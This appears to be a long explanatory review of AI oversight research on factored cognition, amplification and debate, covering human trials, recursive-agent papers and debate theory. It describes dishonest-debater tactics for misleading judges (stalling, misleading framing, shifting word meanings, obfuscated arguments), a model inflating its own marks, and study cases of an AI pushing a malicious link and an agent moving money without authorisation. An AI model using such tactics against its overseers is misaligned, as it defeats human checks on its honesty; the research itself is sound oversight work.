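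In principle this arrangement can carry out any computation, because people can follow the steps of any program. Ought argues that if it fails on some problem, it will be because people working in short stints could not *find* the right steps. The hardest case in the talk is an exercise from the middle of a maths textbook. A student who reaches it has solved dozens of easier exercises and developed a feel for the subject. Participants who have never opened the book, and who leave after 15 minutes, would have to replace that feel with written instructions, and Ought did not know how they would do it.

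Decomposition can also require too many people. If each person gives two subquestions to two other people, the number of people doubles at each level and exceeds a million after twenty levels. Automating nine-tenths of the steps barely helps because the total grows so fast. Distillation is supposed to solve this by replacing a whole branch of the tree with one call to a trained model. Ought believed that this would need much better machine learning than existed in 2018, and that in some fields it would almost certainly not work efficiently.

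Zhu supports the hypothesis by arguing that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. In Zhu's example, someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in $2{,}000 \times 100^3$, or two billion, years. The example assumes what is in dispute, that a slower thinker needs only more time. Some ideas may be out of a person's reach however long they work.

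Ought later clarified that factored cognition is a research question and not a safety method, because even if reasoning can be divided up, someone still has to turn that into a way of training trustworthy models. Ought's later primer, *Factored Cognition*, also slightly relaxes the isolation between tasks by describing them as "mostly independent".

### Every branch or one

The same tree of claims can represent both amplification and debate. The tree in the earlier example, where each claim rests on ten more down to a thousand leaf claims, has 1,111 claims. Amplification needs an answer to every one, while a debate follows a single disputed path and examines only four, the conclusion and one claim at each level below it.

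In training, amplification never works through the whole tree of subquestions at once. The person reads ten subanswers from a model that has already learned to answer the questions beneath them. All ten have to be right, or at least good enough together, but nobody in the process is assigned to challenge them, so one false claim at a leaf can make the answers above it wrong without anyone noticing. In a debate, the critic is rewarded for finding that claim. But debaters answer subquestions to defend a position, while the copies of the model in amplification, as Christiano and colleagues point out, have no stake in the larger answer because each trains only to answer the question it receives.

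In theory, debate and amplification can solve about the same range of problems. Complexity theorists can define the class PSPACE either through games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller problems, as amplification does. Irving and colleagues therefore expected the two methods to have similar capabilities.

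In debate, a human judge has to decide which side won. Debate works if lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of that judge. In amplification, the person has to think of the right subquestions and then combine the answers, so it works if lying is harder than exposing a lie with the questions a person would think to ask. Debate has the advantage when good questions are hard to find, because the opposing debater looks for the weak point and the judge only has to recognise it.

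Debate can also be shorter than amplification. Suppose someone can compare any two holiday destinations and wants the best of a thousand. In a debate, one debater names a destination and the other wins by naming a better one, so two statements are enough. Amplification would have to run a knockout tournament of ten rounds. Irving and colleagues note that this advantage disappears if the model that writes the subquestions is trained as an opponent and rewarded for exposing inconsistencies in the answers, though that change largely merges the two proposals.

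### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote his objections to Christiano's plan in March 2018, and Christiano replied to them one by one.

Yudkowsky doubted that a system made of well-meaning parts would itself be well-meaning. A large number of decent people, each following rules for writing symbols on paper, could together run a computer program that none of them understands. If the program did something harmful, their decency would make no difference, because none of them could see what it was doing. Christiano agreed that this can happen, but said he had never argued that good parts guarantee a good whole. He thought harm came from specific kinds of optimisation. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do any of the harmful kinds, combine the agents in ways that add ability without introducing those kinds, and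 repeat the process.

Zhu gives an example of how the combination could go wrong. One group of assistants, asked to raise YouTube's revenue, decides that the site needs more views. A second group, told only that the site needs more views, triples them by counting each one three times. Zhu lists preventing such failures among the plan's main unsolved problems.

Yudkowsky also questioned the distillation step. He was attracted to the plan's use of imitation, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's good qualities and no hidden bad ones. Training for a score doesn't ensure this. A program rewarded for solving Rubik's cubes might also use the computer's memory to send out phone signals, and the test would not detect it. But he thought that a perfect imitator would have to be more capable than the person it imitates, and so would itself be dangerous, while an imperfect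 one could have many hidden bad qualities.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped that the amplified system, being stronger than the model in training, could inspect that model's reasoning and notice harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding the rare situations in which a model would behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said he would largely give up hope for the approach if either proved impossible. Yudkowsky objected that one way of screening out bad imitators would make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

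Their disagreement about ability was harder to settle. Yudkowsky imagined copies of someone who knows only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and works for only one day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that can't be understood without calculus. He allowed that they might carry out the steps of a larger program that invents it, but then none of them would understand the result well enough to judge whether it was being put to good use. Christiano expected that people with little time each would still eventually arrive at good enough answers. He saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided up, and proposed looking for simple, concrete tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and trying them.

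## What happened when tasks were split up in practice?

Ought ran trials much like the ones Christiano suggested, with people in place of AI models. In later studies, language models split up the tasks, and the results depended heavily on the kind of task.

### People who saw only a fragment

At the end of 2018, Ought was using two web apps, Mosaic and Relay, for its trials (Ought, 2018). In Mosaic, participants answered questions by passing subquestions to one another. Relay didn't have this structure, so that Ought could see how people would divide the work without being told how. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, acknowledged that the early trials were small and used people who already knew the research.

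In relay programming, a programmer works on a hard problem for about ten minutes and then hands it to the next one, who has only the notes left behind. One puzzle suggested for the game is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, including itself. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, the cube of 345, can be rearranged to make two other cubes. The person who suggested the puzzle expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but thought five hours would probably be enough. So the game tests whether thirty ten-minute turns can replace five hours of work by one person.

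One participant found that how well this worked depended on the handover. A problem about prime numbers went well because the next step, writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, was clear and fitted into ten minutes. On other problems the participant received a ten-page document listing everything that earlier programmers had tried, with no next step, and in a few cases spent the whole ten minutes reading it. In a version with maths problems, described in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, the groups struggled, and the organiser could not tell whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software.

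Ought (2020) later tested whether people could check an argument by each judging one part of it. One person read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." That person then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. Someone else who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step. Other participants judged one step each, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument.

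These participants exposed some arguments for false claims because at least one step looked implausible. But they often disagreed about whether a step was sound, which made the method unreliable even for short arguments. Suppose an argument has five sound steps, each participant has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the step they see, and a single rejection causes the whole argument to be rejected. Then about 41% of such arguments would be rejected ($1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$).

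### Books and questions in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books by splitting up the task. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. It learned to summarise passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. People wrote and compared summaries of short stretches of text, so nobody had to read a whole book to train the model.

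For the test, people who had read the books rated summaries of 40 popular titles from 2020 on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues also noted that the summary of an early chapter in a mystery novel may well leave out a detail that seems trivial until a later chapter shows why it matters.

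Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the method to summarize one. It is still useful for checking, because a reader who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it back through the tree to the passage it came from.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic split questions for a different reason, which was to make a model's written reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that it better reflects how the model arrived at its answer. A model that writes its reasoning in one go may already have settled on an answer and be justifying it. In their most thorough method, the model wrote subquestions, answered each one in a fresh session that did not contain the original question, and then combined the answers.

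The researchers measured faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably did not depend on the reasoning. Answers changed more often when the model had answered the subquestions in separate sessions. This method also made the model less susceptible to hints that pointed towards a wrong answer, because those sessions did not include the hint. It was somewhat less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, but a reader who finds a mistake in it has a reason to doubt the answer.

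### Passing the uncertain parts to people

A more direct test of oversight is whether people judge better when a model divides up the question for them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and non-experts who were paid to take part online. The model split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. If its confidence was below 0.8, as it was for about one in five subtasks, the subtask went to a person. The model then combined all the answers into one.

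Xu and colleagues used this only on questions where the model was least confident. The table shows the number of correct answers on the 122 test questions, using the majority answer when several people worked on the same question.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | People with delegated subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
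| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spotting suspicious AI behaviour | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Splitting helped most clearly with questions that link several facts, though the gain was only two questions out of twenty. A typical question asks for the politician who joined a certain council in the same year as two other events. Each fact can be looked up separately, and the model sent almost half of these subtasks to people.

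The larger gain on long stories doesn't show that people had become better at checking the model. Only 0.5% of those subtasks reached a person, and the final score was the same as the model's own. Xu and colleagues suggest that the split directed attention to the relevant passages, which may be useful for answering questions about stories.

The most serious failure was on a task where participants read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and had to say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People working alone got 9 of the 17 right, and with delegated subtasks the number fell to zero. (The paper's introduction lists the change as "+0pp", but its detailed results give an accuracy of 0%.) Guessing on a yes-or-no question should get about half right, so the combined answers may often not have addressed the question.

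The subtasks in two cases support this explanation, because none of them involved checking whether the AI was doing something it shouldn't. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link, and the model split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weed removal and how to keep cats away. In the other case, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced fourteen subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all fourteen confidently and sent none to a person.

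### A higher score with fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to fix this. In their version, the model states the overall aim and explains how each subtask serves it. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which people can edit, and leaves the rest blank. It can split unresolved subtasks again before proposing a final answer for the person to review. The study covered 3,957 questions, most of them related to safety, and took the most common answer among three people as the committee's verdict.

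The redesign avoided the earlier collapse. On held-out records of AI agents that may have been sabotaging their tasks, committees with subtask help were right 71.7% of the time, the same as Gemini 3 Flash, the Google model that wrote the subtasks. Across all the questions, committee accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. Accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on the questions that Gemini got right when it answered alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong.

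Converting these percentages to 1,000 questions shows how both results can be true. Gemini would get about 634 right and 366 wrong.

| Correct committee answers per 1,000 questions | Where Gemini was right | Where Gemini was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| With subtask help | 565 | 80 | 645 |

The committees gained 72 correct answers on questions Gemini got right and lost 52 on questions it got wrong, a net gain of 20. But the number of Gemini's errors that they could have corrected fell by about 40%. Someone who copied Gemini every time would have scored 634, better than the unassisted committees, without correcting any mistakes. Trading corrections for a higher score might be fair for a person who just needs an answer, but it is bad for an overseer, whose value lies in the cases where the model is wrong.

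It also limits what any later step can recover. If a perfect referee chose between Gemini's answer and the committee's on every question, the pair would get 766 right without help and about 714 with help.

On detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with subtask help, while people accepted more of the safe plans. This may be partly because people were mostly reviewing the model's answers instead of supplying missing ones. In a set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks.

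Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected ratings with and without help in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Access to information may also have differed, because the model that wrote the subtasks could not search the web, and nobody knows how many participants did. The pattern recurred with another kind of help, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed three possible answers with reasons, and accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

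Xu and colleagues did not find this pattern with their version of subtask help. On questions the model got wrong, individual participants were right 19.3% of the time working alone and 20.5% with delegated subtasks. That comparison covers only 76 questions, all chosen because the model was unsure, so it provides little evidence about the confident errors that an overseer most needs to catch.

### Splitting to solve and splitting to check

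AI systems split tasks much more successfully when they can do all the work themselves. Coding and research agents now start copies of themselves to handle parts of a job, and three papers from 2026 develop the idea.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, train a model to decide when to hand over a subtask and what to ask for. Each copy can start further copies, which creates a tree of agents. An agent with task $X$ receives the reward

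$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|}\sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c),$$

where $s$ measures success, $C(X)$ is the set of subtasks it handed over and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an agent that solves its task and sees one of its two subtasks succeed receives $1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.2$. Using the average means that an agent can't raise its reward just by creating more subtasks.

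In one test, Gandhi and colleagues had agents make an item by following recipes, and some ingredients had recipes of their own. They trained the model on recipes four to six levels deep, and it learned to solve recipes seven to nine levels deep. Trained agents could also work through documents too long for one copy of the model to read. On tasks with independent parts, they finished up to 2.5 times faster than a single agent.

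Scoring the subtasks is harder, because the agent invents them and there is no answer key. Gandhi and colleagues used an automatic checker where they had one, and GPT-5-mini as a judge for long documents. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues have the agent write marking criteria before each subtask begins. The same model also splits the task, does the work and marks it. They warn that if all these steps were rewarded only for the final result, the model could learn to give itself higher marks without improving. So they use an outside checker or judge to train the model to write criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones. The method beat strong recursive agents by an average of 5.38 percentage points on the recipe task and 13.14 on a second benchmark.

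There is also a theoretical reason to expect splitting to help. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that a model that can call itself on subtasks can carry out a computation of $2^s$ steps while reading only the original input and an amount of extra text proportional to $s$ at any one time. A billion steps is about $2^{30}$, so the extra text would be some fixed multiple of 30 tokens. A model that keeps all its reasoning in one sequence would need exponentially more. They also trained small recursive models on logic puzzles and four-by-four Go, and these solved longer problems than models that reasoned in a single sequence.

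None of these papers tests whether a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. Splitting a task helps solve it if the final answer comes out right, which much of this work checks automatically against a known answer. Supervision requires pieces that the judge can assess and that together settle the question, even when nobody knows the answer.

The two aims can conflict. In the design that Yang and colleagues study, a copy that finishes its subtask saves space by returning only the result and discarding its reasoning. For example, an agent planning a trip might ask a copy of itself for the cheapest flight. The copy compares two hundred fares and reports "£412, via Lisbon". The agent can continue planning with that, but a person checking the price would need the two hundred fares, or at least a reason to believe that the copy had looked at them.

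### How the pieces fail to add up

Some questions lose essential information when they are split up. In the study by Xu and colleagues, delegation got only one of twelve graduate-level science questions right, a chemistry problem that already came as a sequence of steps. Others required considering several constraints together, such as a molecule's symmetry and the signals it produces in a scanner. On some of these, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask but still combined the results into a wrong answer, and no later step could catch the mistake.

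The split may also leave out the difficult part. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini turned each character's statement into formal logic, which is easy, but included no subtask for working out which combination of statements could be true. It left that to the final step, where no person was involved.

Subtasks can also push people towards a conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe a case where raters had to choose the better of two replies to a writer worried about the effect of streaming on the art. All three unassisted raters chose the reply that engaged with the writer's point, but three others, who had subtask help, all chose the one that opened with generic reassurance. The model had answered its own subquestions, including which reply validated the writer's concern more fully, and nearly all its answers favoured the reassuring reply. It also noted that the two replies had the same middle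 and ending, but this didn't change the conclusion. The subtasks looked like an analysis but mostly restated the model's preference.

People can fail to combine the pieces of a split-up task even when the model's own answer is correct. One task was to name a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of Danish musician and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only subquestions, some with answers filled in. Each rater started from a different subquestion and arrived at a different wrong director.

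Errors also accumulate with the length of a task, as they do with the depth of the tree in amplification. If a task has 1,000 independent steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 0.004%. To get all 1,000 steps right nine times in ten, each step could fail only about once in 9,500 attempts.

This is a worst case because it assumes that every step matters and that nobody catches a mistake. For example, a wrong detail in the summary of one chapter may never reach the summary of the book. Repeating steps can also reduce errors. If three independent workers do each step and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong step drops from 1% to about 0.03%, and all 1,000 steps come out right about 74% of the time.

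However, this only works if the workers make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same ones. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's results, compared with 0.41 between a model's results and people's. A model's confidence doesn't reliably show which steps to repeat, either. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence on the tasks about suspicious behaviour, and none was much better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

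### Is finding the split the hard part?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued against decomposition in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022). He says that people have a poor record of dividing up hard problems, and that much of the difficulty is finding a division whose pieces fit together. A company can hire a thousand engineers, but someone still has to decide what each should build, and may find out only at the end that the parts don't fit. If finding the right subquestions takes as much understanding as answering the original question, a supervisor who lacks that understanding gains little from many helpers.

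Defenders reply that the early trials did not fairly test the full proposal. Nobody expected a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises in short stints without further tricks. Ought had planned for much larger trees, in which software would choose some of the splits and reuse earlier answers. It also picked tasks where success would have supported a case for safety, so failing at them doesn't show that the approach can't work. In amplification, the subquestions go to a model trained on many earlier ones, which is better prepared than a person who is new to the problem and has ten minutes and a document to read.

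The theorem by Yang and colleagues partly supports this reply, since it shows that any problem a computer can solve can be divided into small pieces. But the proof gets the pieces by following a program that already solves the problem, with each piece covering one step of the computation, so someone must have found that program first. The number of nested calls may also grow exponentially, in which case a person could not check them all.

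The recursive agents are better evidence that models can learn to find useful splits, though such splits were easier to find in their tests than they would be in most research. Some tasks had obvious parts, such as the ingredients listed in a recipe or the sections of a long transcript. Gandhi and colleagues also tested research questions that had been built by moving from one linked fact to the next, so each already contained a chain of smaller questions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, delegation helped people most clearly on questions with this same structure. Wentworth's objection still stands for questions without a built-in chain, such as which of two transport systems a city should build.

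## Why can an honest debater lose?

In a debate, the debaters choose how to split the problem into parts, and a dishonest debater can look for a split that hides the flaw in their argument. A team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano spent much of 2019 and 2020 studying how dishonest debaters do this and which rules would stop them, with people playing every role.

### Debates about icebergs

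Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the 2019 trials. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of someone who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one of them, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much.)

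The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They thought honesty should have a clear and systematic advantage, so a small gain over a baseline would not have been enough.

The first debates, which were free-form with turns of up to 350 characters, did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour. The liar often evaded the honest debater's objections, although in theory the honest debater can point to the flaw and the debate is then decided on it. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The liar asked what "varying" meant and added a new question, to stall and regain control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions each side had answered. In Kovařík and Carey's formal model, a liar can similarly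 stall for a round by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix.

Dishonest debaters also did well when they framed the problem first, in a misleading way. Each claim they then made could be true, and the honest debater spent the debate attacking the framing and never got to explain a better one.

### One claim at a time

Barnes and colleagues responded by structuring the debates. In each round, both debaters simultaneously state an argument of two to four claims, and then each objects to parts of the other's. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round. The last round is about a very narrow claim, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

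Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can. Later rules therefore let a debater choose the topic by giving up a small part of their score. An honest debater who sees a real mistake gives up points a few times to reach it and then wins them back, while a liar facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake. Without this penalty, a liar could steer every debate towards an irrelevant question and force a draw. Barnes worried about draws as much as losses, because a method that always ends in a draw is unusable.

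Another rule dealt with true claims that together give a false impression. It let the honest debater move the debate to what those claims imply, by asking which answer is better given the claims in that round.

### Asking an earlier copy

Narrowing the debate made it easier to shift the meaning of a word, because each round dropped most of the context. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one chose the meaning that made that step true. Honest debaters could not reliably explain this in 250 characters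 to someone new to the idea of displacement.

The remedy was *cross-examination*. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is now under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. A debate about prime numbers shows how this catches a liar:

1. The liar claims that there are five primes up to 10. (There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7.)
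2. To support this, the liar counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".
3. The honest debater asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.
4. If the copy says yes, the liar has counted 5 twice, and the honest debater attacks the addition. If it says no, the only prime in the range is 7, and the honest debater attacks the count.

The honest debater can ask the copy the same question several times and show the judge any contradiction. Nobody can copy a person, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate answers after reading the debate only up to the original statement.

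With perfect players, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which most experts believe is larger. But cross-examination may make training harder. A liar does best when its answers agree with those of its own saved copies but its opponent can't predict them, even though the liar, the copies and the opponent are all the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium.

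### A flaw that nobody can find

These rules help an honest debater who knows where the mistake is, but Barnes found a case where she didn't know. She was arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, both jets reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet reaches farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

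In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described such cases as *obfuscated arguments*. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, perhaps because they have a different argument against it.
2. The argument for it has a great many steps, and one or a few false ones are enough to make it invalid.
3. Neither debater knows which steps are false.
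4. The judge can check only a few steps, and accepts the argument if those are correct.

So the liar will usually win. If one step in 1,000 is false and the honest debater has to guess which, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the right one. The liar wins the other 999 debates, so training reinforces the false answer far more often than it penalises it. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the false one. If 100 of the steps were false, 44 random checks would find at least one 99% of the time. Debate can therefore still handle long arguments that fail only when many of their steps are wrong.

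A liar can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano show how with formal logic. To defend a false statement $F$, the liar picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is true, the second claim is false. If $A$ is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true because its condition doesn't hold. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether $A$ is true. The liar can split each of these claims in the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ claims, of which one is false. The honest debater has to guess in each round, and the chance of guessing right all ten times is 1 in 1,024. To do this in ordinary language, the liar looks for relevant subclaims that an honest debater might make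 and that have about a 50% chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong.

Factoring large numbers provides another example. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is not prime, but no known practical method can find its factors. A liar says that it has no factors below some number $X$ and none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but a debater who could tell which for any $X$ could find the factors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that the security of RSA encryption depends on such factoring being infeasible.

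Barnes and Christiano doubt that this lie would succeed. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the quick test is much easier than finding factors, so the liar's failure to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that the proof is correct. They saw no similar way to expose the obfuscated arguments they wrote about physics.

### Why not distrust long arguments?

A judge could reject any argument too long to check, but a liar could exploit that rule too. Suppose the honest debater gives a sound argument of 1,000 steps for a true conclusion. The liar replies that it must contain a mistake somewhere but that they can't say where, which is exactly what an honest critic of an obfuscated argument would say.

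Checking a few steps hardly helps. If the judge begins by thinking that a sound argument and one with a single false step are equally likely, and ten random steps turn out to be correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.99} \approx 50.3\%.$$

A judge who trusts long arguments will accept obfuscated ones, but distrusting them means rejecting every true claim that needs a long argument. There may be many such claims, because experts often reach an answer quickly using concepts and instincts that a layperson lacks, and in a debate they have to justify every shortcut. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of their physics problems, each argument had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. The largest disagreement over any of the lowest-level claims was between near certainty and 96% confidence. To side with the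 honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The honest debater might instead try to convince the judge that the liar's argument looks suspicious. Barnes told Filan that she could sometimes sense when an argument was suspicious in mechanics, where arguments from energy tend to be simpler, but that she would have no idea in quantum physics. Debaters who do have this sense get it from solving many problems, and debate is bad at conveying knowledge that doesn't break down into steps. A model may have a lot of knowledge like this, such as a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training, without retaining the examples that would justify it.

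### The assumption that fails

The 2018 analysis assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the judge could treat an opponent's failure to point out a flaw as evidence that there was none. A real debater may fail to point one out only because it was too hard to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the assumption of unlimited computing power too strong, and they designed their newer protocol to make obfuscation a losing strategy.

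Barnes and Christiano conclude that, without that assumption, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. In complexity theory this corresponds to the class MA, in which one party writes out a complete proof and a checker reads it, using limited time and possibly random numbers. Debate might still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computation used in training. If the debaters can write out the whole argument, a model trained to imitate the judge could check every step without an elaborate debate.

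The same problem affects amplification. If someone splits a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, the result may look just like a good answer from a good split until somebody examines the whole tree of subquestions.

Barnes and Christiano's work is good evidence that obfuscated arguments are possible, but it is unclear how often a trained model would find them or how often its opponent would be fooled. Researchers already knew that optimal play could be too hard for real debaters. Barnes and Christiano observed that people could exploit this in ordinary language, apparently on every physics problem they had studied. But their team wrote and assessed the arguments itself, and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" the problem, though she was pessimistic about it. *An alignment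 safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still lists them as an unsolved problem.

### What does debate need to achieve?

In online discussions, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has defended a more limited aim for debate. One critic asked him to imagine an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know this is impossible, but your boss has never heard of conservation of energy and can see the box powering a device. Shah replied that the boss would only have to judge the point in dispute. You would claim that energy can't be created, that electricity is energy and that the box has no endless source of it. The inventor would have to dispute one of these claims, and that dispute might come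 down to the results of past experiments. The critic then asked what happens if the boss can't grasp the idea of energy at all. Shah said he didn't expect such a large gap, given unlimited time for explanation, and would want to keep the gap between judge and debaters small. The theory of debate doesn't ensure that the gap is small, so this depends on how the method is used.

If the inventor sincerely believes in the box, Shah considers the case out of scope, because debate is meant to produce "the best answer given the AI's knowledge" rather than the truth itself. This limit seems reasonable, since two copies of a model can't supply a fact that neither knows. It also fits a central worry about advanced AI, that a model might know its plan is harmful and not tell anyone. But someone who relies on a research report needs it to be true, so they also need evidence that the debaters are well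 informed.

Obfuscated arguments are a problem even for this limited aim. Both debaters know that RSA-2048 has factors, so a judge who concludes that it has none has not received the best answer given the AI's knowledge. Shah accepts that pointing out the trick won't work if both debaters know from theory that the box is impossible but can't find the inventor's specific error.

He suggested cross-examining the inventor by, roughly, wiping its memory and asking a new question, to show that it would call perpetual motion impossible in another context. This goes further than the OpenAI rule, under which the saved copy remembers the debate up to its own statement and so knows which side it is on. The critic objected that if you have an honest debater, you could ask it directly and skip the debate. Shah answered that penalising inconsistency gives honest strategies an advantage in training. His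 answer is plausible if the model usually answers neutral questions truthfully, but a model that has learned to give the same false answer in every context would pass the cross-examination.

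## What do newer debate rules guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Since 2023, theorists have designed debate rules for debaters with limited computing power, who can't search arbitrarily long arguments for flaws. They have proved how well an honest debater can do under each set of rules, given certain assumptions. The main uncertainty is whether those assumptions hold for questions people care about.

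Nearly all of these proofs treat human judgement as a *black box*, which answers questions, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, but whose workings nobody can inspect. This is why the rules involve an opponent. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted system can convince a weak checker of the answer to any PSPACE question, but the method needs a precise mathematical description of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the theorem fails once the computation includes a black box, and that competition between two debaters can make up for this.

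### Write out every step, check one

They called their own rules *doubly-efficient debate*, because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs vast resources. Suppose Alice has drafted a long contract, and a patient reader could confirm that it does what the client wants by working through $T$ steps. Some steps are routine. Others need human judgement, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. The debate has three moves:

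1. Alice writes out all $T$ steps.
2. Bob accepts the argument or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, reading only the earlier lines it depends on.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work himself. If every step is right, any step Bob names will pass the judge's check. Alice and Bob use what they have learned to predict what people would say about each step, and only the judge consults actual people.

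For judgements on which everyone agrees, the theorem covers any problem that such a plan can solve in $T$ steps. If $l$ is the length of the longest question put to a person, then

$$\text{honest debater's time} = O(T\log T), \quad \text{judge's time} = O(l\log T), \quad \text{human judgements} = O(1).$$

The $O$ means "grows no faster than", so $O(1)$ is a number that stays the same however long the argument gets. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because that power helps a dishonest debater little when it has to write down every step where Bob can see it.

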